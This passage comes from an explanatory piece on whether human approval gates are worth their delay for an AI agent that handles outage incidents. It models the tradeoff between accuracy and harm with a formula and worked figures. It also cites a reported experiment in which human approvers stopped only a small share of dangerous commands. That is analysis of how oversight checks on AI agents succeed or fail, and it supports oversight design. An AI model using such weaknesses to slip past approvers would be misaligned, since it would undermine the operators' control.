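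With a 95% accurate agent and the smaller harm, the gate makes the average incident 6.5 minutes longer. The wait adds 5 minutes every time, and stopping right actions adds another 5.7 on average. Stopping wrong actions saves only 4.2 minutes on average, because they are rare. If a wrong action adds 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, the same agent needs the gate. Without it, the average incident lasts 73 minutes, longer than the 60 minutes the engineer would take alone.

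If *a* is the agent's accuracy and *H* the number of minutes that a wrong action adds, the gate shortens the average incident when

0.7 × (1 − a) × H > 5 + 6a

The left side is the time saved by stopping wrong actions. The right side is the 5-minute wait plus the time lost by stopping right actions. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, requiring approval is worthwhile once a mistake would add more than 70 minutes. The threshold rises to about five hours at 95% and about 26 hours at 99%. A company that removes approvals only because its agent has become more accurate is therefore ignoring how much time a mistake would add.

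An 80% accurate agent should only advise when the larger harm applies, because even with the gate the incident would last 104 minutes on average, far longer than the engineer's 60. Advice may also be better in milder cases. If it shortened the engineer's work by 44%, the reduction Google reports for its dashboards, the incident would last about 34 minutes, compared with 39 for an 80% accurate agent with a gate. If it shortened the work by only 10%, the incident would last 54 minutes, longer than with the gated agent.

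The gate also has to stop wrong actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's approvers did no better, but never stopped a right action, the first average would be about 48 minutes, slightly worse than with no gate. An automatic check that takes seconds would avoid most of the wait, but it would still delay the repair whenever it stopped a right action.

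The model uses a single number for accuracy, but an agent is probably less accurate in unfamiliar incidents, which can also be the most damaging. An overall rate of 95% could consist of 98% on routine faults and 60% on rare ones, so a company should estimate accuracy separately for each kind of incident and action. The model also measures outcomes in minutes, which can't represent the permanent loss of orders.

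If an agent restarted one of the shop's payment servers by mistake, the shop would lose a few minutes, so an agent that is right 95% of the time could restart a server without approval, as long as it saves a copy of the server's memory first. Moving all the traffic could take the whole shop offline for hours. If a failed move would add 20 hours of downtime, requiring approval would be worth the delay even for an agent that was right 98% of the time.
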